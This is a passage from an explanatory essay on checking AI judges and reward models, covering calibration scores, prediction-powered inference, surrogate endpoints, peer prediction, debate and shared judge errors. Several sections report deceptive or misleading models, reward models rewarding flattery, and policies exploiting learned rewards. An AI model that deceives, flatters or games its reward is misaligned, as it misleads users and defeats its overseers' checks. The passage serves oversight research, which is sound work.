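*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of the mismatch. To estimate it, researchers sort the cases into bins with similar stated probabilities and calculate

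ECE = Σ (n<sub>b</sub>/N) |a<sub>b</sub> − c<sub>b</sub>|

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total, c<sub>b</sub> is the average stated probability in the bin and a<sub>b</sub> is the share that turned out good. The 100 essays all fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.20.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a good essay and 0 for a bad one. Lower is better. Each good essay adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each bad one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. If every case in a bin has the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into

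Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (c<sub>b</sub> − a<sub>b</sub>)² over all the cases, and lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average of (a<sub>b</sub> − ā)², where ā is the overall share of good essays. It measures how well the judge separates good essays from bad ones. Uncertainty is ā(1 − ā), which depends only on the essays and is 0.24 here. The table compares four judges of the same 100 essays. The last two judges sort the essays into the same two halves, one with 45 good essays and the other with 15.

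| Stated chance of being good | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every essay | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% for every essay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the better half, 30% for the other | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 60% for the better half, 50% for the other | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.09 | 0.215 |

A judge that always states the average is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing an essay. The judge in the last row has the worst ECE of the four, yet picking from the half it ranks higher yields a good essay 90% of the time. The company can also easily correct this judge's numbers by checking some essays and then reading "60%" as 90% and "50%" as 30%. This kind of correction doesn't help with a judge that gives every essay the same number.

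ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. If a judge assigns a 60% chance of being good to essays that are good 80% of the time, and an 80% chance to an equal number that are good 60% of the time, it ranks the two groups in the wrong order. But if both groups share a bin, the average assigned probability and the actual share of good essays are both 70%, so the ECE is zero.

The Brier score is useful in training because it rewards honesty. If an essay has a 60% chance of being good, a judge that states a probability of c has an expected score of (c − 0.6)² + 0.24, which is lowest (best) when c is 0.6.

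### Confidence that stays bunched

Several training methods use this property to teach language models to state how sure they are. One of them gives an answer the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence earns −0.90, while a wrong answer given with 30% confidence earns −0.09.

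Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that training with the reward above had a limited effect on the confidence models state. Before training, three small open models gave nearly all their answers to maths problems one of a few high confidence values, whether the answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 50%. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with this reward lowered its ECE, but it still used only a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

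This happens because a model learns only from what it tries. In their analysis, training pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, but states "95%" confidence in 99 attempts out of 100 and "30%" in the other one. Stating "30%" earns more reward on average, but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value equally often.

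Their remedy, CalibSFT, shows the model examples with a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the success rate is 30%, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns the reasoning only from right answers, but learns the confidence from all of them.

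The table gives averages over eight sets of maths problems like those in training and eight sets of more general questions. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | Ranking, maths | ECE, general | Ranking, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 71.9% | 46.9% | 65.7% |
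| Reward only | 14.5% | 82.4% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Examples only | 14.2% | 79.9% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| Examples, then reward | 8.6% | 86.3% | 18.2% | 71.3% |

The reward improved both calibration and ranking on these separate tests, but only calibration during the training run. Training on the examples alone made the model much better calibrated on general questions but slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so the untrained model's ranking was a better guide to which answers to trust. The best version was still off by 18 points on general questions. Every version relied on questions with known answers, so a company training an adviser this way would need to know which advice was good.

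### Calibrated to raters, wrong about the target

A reward model trained on human ratings converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people will prefer one to the other. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 70% of the time. A model that scores the flattering answer 0.85 higher predicts 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the honest answer would have done the user more good, the model still scores the worse answer higher, and more ratings of the same kind will reinforce that error.

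The word "calibrated" therefore means little unless we know what the probabilities were compared with. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes how to calibrate AI judges and defines the ground truth as the share of annotators who would prefer an answer. This definition is sensible if the goal is to predict opinion, since a judge should treat a 55–45 split differently from a unanimous vote, but it doesn't test whether the majority is right.

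A judge can be calibrated to people and still teach a model the wrong preferences. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that calibration restricts only the judge's average error among pairs to which it gives the same probability. For example, suppose one answer is more honest in half of the pairs and one is warmer in the other half, and the judge always gives that answer a 70% chance of being preferred. If people prefer the more honest answer 80% of the time and the warmer answer 60% of the time, the average is 70% and the judge is calibrated. But a reward model fitted to the judge gives honesty and warmth the same bonus of 0.85, while one fitted to people gives 1.39 for honesty and 0.41 for warmth. The first model therefore scores an honest, cold answer and a warm, dishonest one equally, while the second predicts that people would choose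 the honest one 73% of the time.

Errors that cancel over all pairs may also fail to cancel over the pairs a company chooses to show the judge. If the company mostly chooses pairs that test warmth, where the judge exaggerates, the reward model will learn mostly from exaggerated judgments.

### Correcting an average

A company often wants to know only how good its model's answers are on average. Suppose its judge scores 10,000 answers between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.80. The company also has trusted labels for 200 other randomly sampled answers. On those, the judge's scores average 0.79 and the labels average 0.65, so the judge's scores are too high by 0.14 on average. Subtracting 0.14 from 0.80 gives a corrected estimate of 0.66.

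This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For N unlabelled and n labelled cases, the estimate is

(average judge score on the N cases) − (average of judge score minus label on the n cases)

and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

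estimate ± 1.96 √(σ²<sub>error</sub>/n + σ²<sub>judge</sub>/N)

Here σ²<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the judge's errors on the labelled cases and σ²<sub>judge</sub> is the variance of its scores. The method works for any judge, however biased, because it measures the bias.

Now suppose that both the judge and the labels simply say "good" or "bad", and that in the labelled sample the judge passed 32 bad answers and failed 4 good ones. This matches the averages above, since (32 − 4)/200 = 0.14. The company could then report one of these:

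| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.80 | ±0.008 |
| 200 labels alone | 0.65 | ±0.066 |
| Judge corrected by the labels | 0.66 | ±0.056 |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but its estimate is badly wrong. Scoring more answers would narrow the interval further without moving the estimate. The corrected interval is about as narrow as 280 labels would give without a judge, which is a useful but modest reduction in labeling. To narrow the interval to ±0.02, the company would need about 1,800 labels even with this judge.

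A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for a yes-or-no judge, the variance from the labelled cases is the judge's error rate minus its squared bias, all divided by the number of labels. If the judge had passed 49 bad answers and failed 21 good ones, its bias would still be 0.14, but the interval would widen to ±0.080.

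*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. In the example the estimate becomes

0.65 + λ(0.80 − 0.79)

With λ = 1 the formula gives the original estimate of 0.66, and with λ = 0 it gives the average of the labels. The 10,000 scores contribute little, because they show only whether the labelled sample was slightly easier or harder than usual.

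The company also needs enough labels to estimate the bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method performs poorly with very few labels, and its software requires at least 15. That minimum is low, since 15 labels would give an interval of about ±0.20 with the judge above.

### The sampling assumption

The guarantee requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to be independent random draws from the same population. The judge also mustn't have trained on the labels. The company can easily break the first condition by labelling the answers that are easiest to label.

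Suppose half of the questions are about health and half are about quarrels, and the judge overrates answers by 0.02 on health and 0.20 on quarrels. Its average bias is 0.11, so an average score of 0.80 should be corrected to 0.69. If doctors can label the health answers but nobody can label the quarrel answers, the company will subtract only 0.02 and report 0.78. The interval around 0.78 may look reasonable because the calculation doesn't account for the missing cases. Following up with users has the same weakness if people whose quarrels ended badly are less likely to reply.

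Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain differences between the two sets. If the company knows that half its questions are about quarrels and has labels for some of those, it can weight the two groups accordingly, but weighting can't make up for a group with no labels.

A correction also applies only to the model whose answers the company checked. Suppose the judge gives version A an average score of 0.80 and version B 0.78. If labels show that the judge overrates A by 0.14 and B by 0.05, the corrected averages are 0.66 and 0.73, and the ranking reverses. This could happen if A flatters more and the judge overrates flattery. Applying A's correction to both versions would have left A ahead.

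### Outcomes that arrive late

All this assumes that someone can supply the labels soon enough to use them. Medicine has long had trouble getting outcomes quickly, because a trial that measures survival can take years. Researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size, instead of the outcome that matters.

A surrogate that predicts the outcome may still be a bad guide to treatment. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter criterion. The surrogate has to capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome, so that once one knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds nothing:

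P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For tumours, this means two patients whose tumours have shrunk by the same amount should have the same chance of survival, whichever drug they took. The criterion fails if one of the drugs also damages the heart.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate measure failing. Some people have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, which doctors regarded as a warning sign of sudden death. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths. The researchers confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate measure when the placebo comparison began.

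After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to a summary in Journal Watch. The drugs did worst on deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which they were supposed to prevent, with 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs early, without knowing why they killed people. They could do this because they had counted deaths as well as heartbeats.

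The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied this result too widely, to patients with heart conditions the trial had not included. A surrogate's success or failure is evidence about a particular treatment in a particular group of people. Similarly, a company that finds thumbs-up ratings are a good guide to the quality of career advice has learned little about whether they are a good guide for marriage advice.

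### Combining several early signs

One early sign rarely captures everything a treatment does, but several together might. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine early signs using two datasets. The first records who was treated and the early signs, but not the final outcome. The second records the early signs and the final outcome, and doesn't need to record who was treated. They use the second dataset to learn how to predict the outcome from the signs. This prediction is the *surrogate index*, and the estimated effect of the treatment on the outcome is its effect on the average index.

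In one example, a school system wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils finish high school. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that in older records, each extra point in maths goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.3. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

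The method requires the treatment to be random, or as good as random after adjusting for people's backgrounds. The signs taken together must also meet Prentice's criterion, and they must predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data, a condition Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

They tested the method on a job-training programme for people on welfare in Riverside, California, which was already known to have raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. To see whether early data could have predicted this, they built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other parts of California. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the effect so far will last.

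| Data used | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside had encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the early advantage faded. After 18 months, the simple method was off by more than five points and the index by 0.3. But after three months the index missed most of the effect, so the early signs need to cover a long enough period.

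The test was also fairly lenient, because the early signs included employment itself and the final outcome was an average that included those early months. Signs of good advice would be less closely tied to its results. The comparability assumption also seems to have been false, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 percentage points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with similar backgrounds and the same first 18 months. The index came close anyway, but nobody could have known this without the later data. Without Prentice's criterion, the 18 months of data establish only that the effect is between −18.6 and 12.4 points.

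Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indexes that have matched the real outcomes of several past studies. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) provides some evidence that this is useful in business. It tried the method on past experiments at Netflix and concluded that being able to run more and shorter experiments was probably worth the loss of reliability.

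Hidden causes are harder to deal with. Someone with a supportive family may feel better after a chat with an AI adviser and also be doing well a year later. An index built from such people would predict a lasting benefit from any advice that cheers users up, even if the family caused both outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change makes people use a service more at first and then leave it sooner. Both that paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) propose ways to allow for hidden causes, but these require further assumptions.

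An index can also stop working because somebody uses it. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on advertisements predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding a second sign, such as time spent on the website, makes the index harder to exploit. Training an adviser on an index of early signs would still reward it for finding the equivalent of clickbait, and the old records couldn't show what it might find.

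### Low test error and high regret

A learned reward that is almost always right on thousands of fresh cases may still be unsafe to train on, because the test measures average error on the answers people collected, while training selects for the answer with the highest score.

Suppose that true rewards range from 0 to 1 and that a learned reward is exact for every answer except one, a worthless answer that it scores as 2. If that answer makes up one in 10,000 test cases, the average test error is 2/10,000 = 0.0002. A policy that fully optimises the learned reward will always give the worthless answer. Its regret, meaning the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is therefore 1, the maximum possible. If the worthless answer were rarer in the test cases, the test error could be arbitrarily small and the regret would still be 1.

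A low enough test error does give a guarantee if no answer is too rare. Let ε be the average error and let every possible answer make up at least a share p of the test cases. The policy goes wrong only if the learned reward overrates the answer it picks, underrates the best one, or both. These two errors must add up to at least the regret, and together they contribute at least p times the regret to the average. Therefore

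regret ≤ ε / p

With ε = 0.0002 and p = 1%, the regret can't exceed 0.02. With p = 0.01%, the limit rises to 2, which rules out nothing. A language model can write so many different answers that p is practically zero, so this guarantee is useless for advice.

More comparisons may not help either, if they compare the wrong answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the usual way of fitting a reward model becomes more accurate with more data on the kinds of answers the data covers. They also show that, for any amount of data, there are cases where the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average.

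For example, suppose people have compared replies A and B a million times and slightly prefer B. They have compared reply C with B only once. C is worse and would win such a comparison 25% of the time, which means its true reward is 1.1 lower than B's. If C happens to win its only comparison, the best fit gives C the highest score the method allows, and the policy always chooses C. Since this happens 25% of the time, the policy's average loss is 0.25 × 1.1 ≈ 0.27, and another million comparisons of A and B wouldn't reduce it.

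Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, judging each answer by a cautious estimate that is lower when there is little data about it. A single win then isn't enough for C to overtake B. With suitable data, the loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. They assume in their proofs that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and nobody has a list of such features for friendship. Pessimism also makes the policy avoid unusual answers even when they are better.

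Accuracy tests also don't measure how quickly a policy can learn from a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still take arbitrarily long to train a policy. Scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 put three answers in the same order as 0, 0.5 and 1, but the tiny differences give the policy very little to learn from.

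The evidence from real reward models is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 100 of them on prompts with one right answer and three wrong ones. Scores on this test predicted well which reward models would pick good answers from a batch, and predicted to some extent which would be good for training. But the highest-scoring reward model could do badly in training if it came from a different model family than the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which concerns individual users' preferences, found a weaker link between benchmark scores and training results. It compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with how the policies trained on those models ranked. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the benchmarks scored 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37.

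### When to check

The company should therefore check its model's answers after training as well as before. Suppose that before training the judge's average is 0.60 and the labels' average is 0.55, so the judge is too generous by 0.05. Training raises the judge's average to 0.90. If the company applies the old correction, it will report 0.85. But labels for 200 of the new answers might average 0.50, which would mean that the model has got worse. Prediction-powered inference would need the new labels to give the right result, because the old ones no longer come from the same population as the answers.

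One check at the end would reveal the damage but not when it began. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run, for example, the decline began at about step 250. A company that spread its labels over several stages could go back to the best version. Each estimate would be less precise, so the company might mistake a small decline, such as the one from 0.55 to 0.50, for chance. But that decline matters less than the gap between 0.50 and the judge's score of 0.90, which even 50 labels would reveal.

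If the company tests 20 versions on the same 200 labelled cases and keeps the one with the best result, that result will tend to be too high because of the optimiser's curse. The company needs fresh labels to find out how good the chosen version is. For the same reason, known answers that help keep a model's valuations accurate during training can't also serve as the final test.

Random checks are also poor at finding rare harmful answers. If none of 200 randomly chosen answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). For an adviser that holds a million conversations a day, that could mean 15,000 harmful answers a day. To find them, the company would have to check answers it expects to be bad, such as those with unusually high scores. Because it didn't choose these cases at random, it would then have to leave them out of its estimate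 of the average or give them less weight.

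## Checks without any known outcomes

For some goals, a company may have no trusted labels. For example, nobody may ever learn whether a man should have apologised to his brother. The company can still collect several opinions of the same advice and study how they relate. This can encourage raters to report their opinions honestly, but it shows whether they are right only if the company knows something about how their mistakes arise.

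### Scoring one rater by another

Paying raters to agree with each other discourages unusual opinions, even honest ones. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed *peer prediction* to avoid this, which pays each rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's.

Their product example works equally well for advice. Suppose half of all advice is sound. Readers find sound advice helpful 85% of the time and unsound advice helpful 45% of the time. Anna and Ben read the same advice, and Anna finds it unhelpful. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is sound falls from 50% to 21%, so the chance that Ben finds it helpful is 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54. If the company paid Anna for matching Ben, she would say "helpful", because Ben is still more likely to say that.

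In peer prediction, the company turns Anna's report into a forecast of Ben's. Her score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to Ben's actual report.

| Anna's report | Forecast that Ben says "helpful" | Score if he does | Score if he doesn't | Average score she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unhelpful" (honest) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Helpful" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

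Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score pays the most on average when the forecast is accurate. If Ben is honest, Anna earns the most on average by being honest too. The company can add a constant to each payment so that nobody loses money.

This requires the company to know how often each kind of advice seems helpful, and the raters to accept its figures. The raters must also want the highest average payment and expect each other to be honest. Once we know whether the advice is sound, Anna's impression must not help us predict Ben's. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings, but those ratings show how often readers agree, not whether the advice they liked was sound.

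### Surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the company to know these figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn more for predicting accurately. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% will say the advice helped them, and 30% do. "Yes" earns ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41 and "no" earns ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13. "Yes" does better, although most people said "no", because it is *surprisingly common*.

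People can expect a higher score for answering honestly because they treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Anna found the advice unhelpful and expects 46% of readers to agree, while readers who found it helpful expect only 29% to find it unhelpful. She therefore expects people to underestimate how common her opinion is. With many readers like those in the first example, she can expect to score about 0.15 for saying "unhelpful" and −0.19 for saying "helpful".

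*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the method can discourage bluffing, but the researchers could confirm the effect only because they knew which items were fake.

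Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out two weaknesses in Prelec's proof. The proof needs an unlimited number of participants. It also shows only that honesty is rewarded at least as well as any other *equilibrium* (a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own), so other equilibria may be rewarded equally well.

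### Coordinated answers

In the original form of peer prediction, raters can score higher in a dishonest equilibrium than in the honest one. If Anna and Ben both say "helpful" whatever they think, each scores ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34 every time, compared with an average of −0.63 if both are honest. Neither can gain by changing alone. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) reports that honesty typically isn't the highest-scoring equilibrium, and shows how to make it the highest-scoring one when raters can have only two kinds of impression.

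Some later schemes discourage fixed answers by using answers to many items. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reviews one that gives raters 1 point for agreeing, minus the rate at which they would agree by chance given how often each rater uses each answer. Two people who always say "helpful" then score 1 − 1 = 0. Honest readers in the first example agree 62.5% of the time and would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, so they score 0.08 on average.

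But raters can also coordinate on something they notice without effort. If half of the advice is long, and both raters call only the long pieces helpful without reading them, they always agree. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so they score 0.5, about six times as much as honest readers. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme can't guarantee that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if it uses only the raters' reports and doesn't know in advance how their impressions are distributed. Such a scheme can't distinguish careful opinions from a shared reaction to length.

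Kong and Schoenebeck prove a related limit. If everyone swapped the words "helpful" and "unhelpful", the pattern of agreement would stay the same, so no scheme in the large class they study can always reward honest answers more than every such swap. They consider swaps unnatural because people would need to coordinate so closely. People could coordinate on length much more easily, and language models might even agree on length without any strategy, if similar training has given them similar preferences.

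Gao and colleagues found a simpler approach for when a few trusted evaluations are available, such as grades from a teaching assistant. The organiser sometimes pays a rater for agreeing with a trusted evaluation and otherwise pays a fixed amount. Each rater then does best by being honest, whatever the other raters do. This approach needed fewer trusted evaluations than the peer-prediction schemes they examined would need to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. A company that can get a few trusted evaluations may therefore do better without peer prediction.

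### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score models' written answers. A separate model, which can be small, estimates how likely another participant is to give a particular answer. It makes this estimate once without help and once after reading the answer it is scoring:

score = ln P(other's answer | this answer) − ln P(other's answer)

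An answer scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if reading it doubles the probability from 0.1 to 0.2, and −ln 2 if reading it halves the probability. Qiu and colleagues reason that a model that understands a problem can often help predict others' mistakes, while a confused model can't help predict a correct solution.

The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. In one set of tests, the participants were copies of the same model, some instructed to be honest and some to deceive. The predictors had 135 million to 7 billion parameters. For comparison, models of the same sizes also judged the answers directly. These judges did worse than random guessing at identifying honesty when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor, and it worked better as the size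 gap grew.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage. The pattern also held when the participants came from different model families, and for a model that had learned, through training on human feedback, to mislead people.

Researchers have also tested peer prediction as a training signal. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

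But weak predictors aren't always better than strong judges. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct. The participants were models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results.

| Size of predictor or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
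| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Low correlations are normal when one of the two measures is only right or wrong, but the change of sign matters because it means that, with the largest predictor, wrong answers tended to get better scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. This is a sensible precaution, but it brings back the need for labels.

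How well the method works also depends on the subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Advice about a quarrel is probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor was less susceptible to this. The theory guarantees only that no participant gains by deceiving alone, so it doesn't cover participants who deceive together. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, though this assumption can be relaxed if the group is large and varied.

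### Labels that predict one another

A single model can also look for a set of labels that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization. It asks how easily a model could guess each label from all the others:

mutual predictability = Σ log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled examples)

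Here x<sub>i</sub> is an example and y<sub>i</sub> its label. If there are four examples and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9, the total is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If it guesses at random between two labels, the total is 4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −2.77.

Giving every example the same label would make each one easy to guess, so the method also penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions as it goes. It keeps every change that improves the total score and occasionally one that doesn't, which helps it escape a bad start.

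Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table shows their accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on the method's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
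| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels were the correct answers, except in the third task, where each label came from one person. People scored only about 60% on the fourth task, so the method brought out an ability that human labels would have obscured. The result on helpful answers is the most relevant to advice, but its "accuracy" meant agreement with the majority of four people. It shows that a model can learn what people generally prefer without seeing their preferences, but not that it can learn what is good for them.

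They also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the comparison could miss errors that the models share.

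The method finds only concepts that the model already treats as important. Wen and colleagues showed this by pretending to like only poems that mention the sun. When they asked for the better poem in each pair without stating this preference, the method did no better than guessing. It would also miss a man's preference for blunt friends, because the labels' consistency doesn't reveal his particular taste. And if a model's idea of good advice includes taking the user's side, labels that follow this idea will predict one another very well.

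### Debate

In *debate*, two AI models argue about whether an answer is right, and a person or a weaker model decides who wins. Unlike peer prediction, which rewards answers that help predict other answers, debate rewards each side for finding flaws in the other's case. Debate can therefore, in principle, expose a mistake that most models make.

Results so far are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested stronger debaters with weaker judges on code and logic tasks that a program could check. Debate worked better than having a single adviser argue a case only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In two pairings of models where debate made no difference, the judge checked far fewer claims once a critic joined. A single critique gave most of the benefit,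 and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges, but hearing one expert argue for one answer did not (accuracy was 51.25% before and 48.75% after). The effect of debate on AI judges varied. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could more easily be due to chance.

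*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents debate rules that have worst-case guarantees in theory for some tasks, but notes that many tasks have such subjective or fuzzy descriptions that people still have to check the results. A judge can check whether an adviser misquoted the man's message to his brother much more easily than whether the adviser was right to value honesty over peace in the family. If neither debater questions that choice, the judge may never think about it.

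### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods except debate is that agreement may come from a shared error. Anna and Ben's example shows why better scoring can't fix this. Suppose the two kinds of advice are flattering and unflattering instead of sound and unsound, and whether advice is flattering is unrelated to whether it is sound. Readers find flattering advice helpful 85% of the time and unflattering advice helpful 45% of the time. Every report, forecast and payment has the same probability as before. Anna and Ben still do best by honestly reporting what they found helpful, but their answers can no longer be used to judge whether the advice was sound.

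AI judges may share habits that people don't have. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had models from 17 developers answer 300 questionnaire items about themselves, 30 times each. Three AI judges and 151 people then rated samples of the models' behavior on five traits. No AI judge rated a model from its own developer.

On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with users, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Someone who compared only the self-descriptions and the AI judges' ratings might have concluded that each confirmed the other. Length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain the agreement between them.

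This is weak evidence of a shared error, though. The match appeared on only one of five traits, and the difference between the two correlations was barely significant even without correcting for multiple comparisons. The AI judges also agreed fairly well with people about responsiveness (correlation 0.59). Contreras calls the pattern suggestive and acknowledges that a single underlying trait might explain all three sets of scores.

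The study gives a clearer example of a shared cue. The AI judges' ratings of a model's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The people were rating unnecessary elaboration, which isn't the same as length.

### What independence would require

Agreement can reveal accuracy if judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the advice is sound, and three judges are each right with probability a, whether the advice is sound or not. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree with probability

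a² + (1 − a)²

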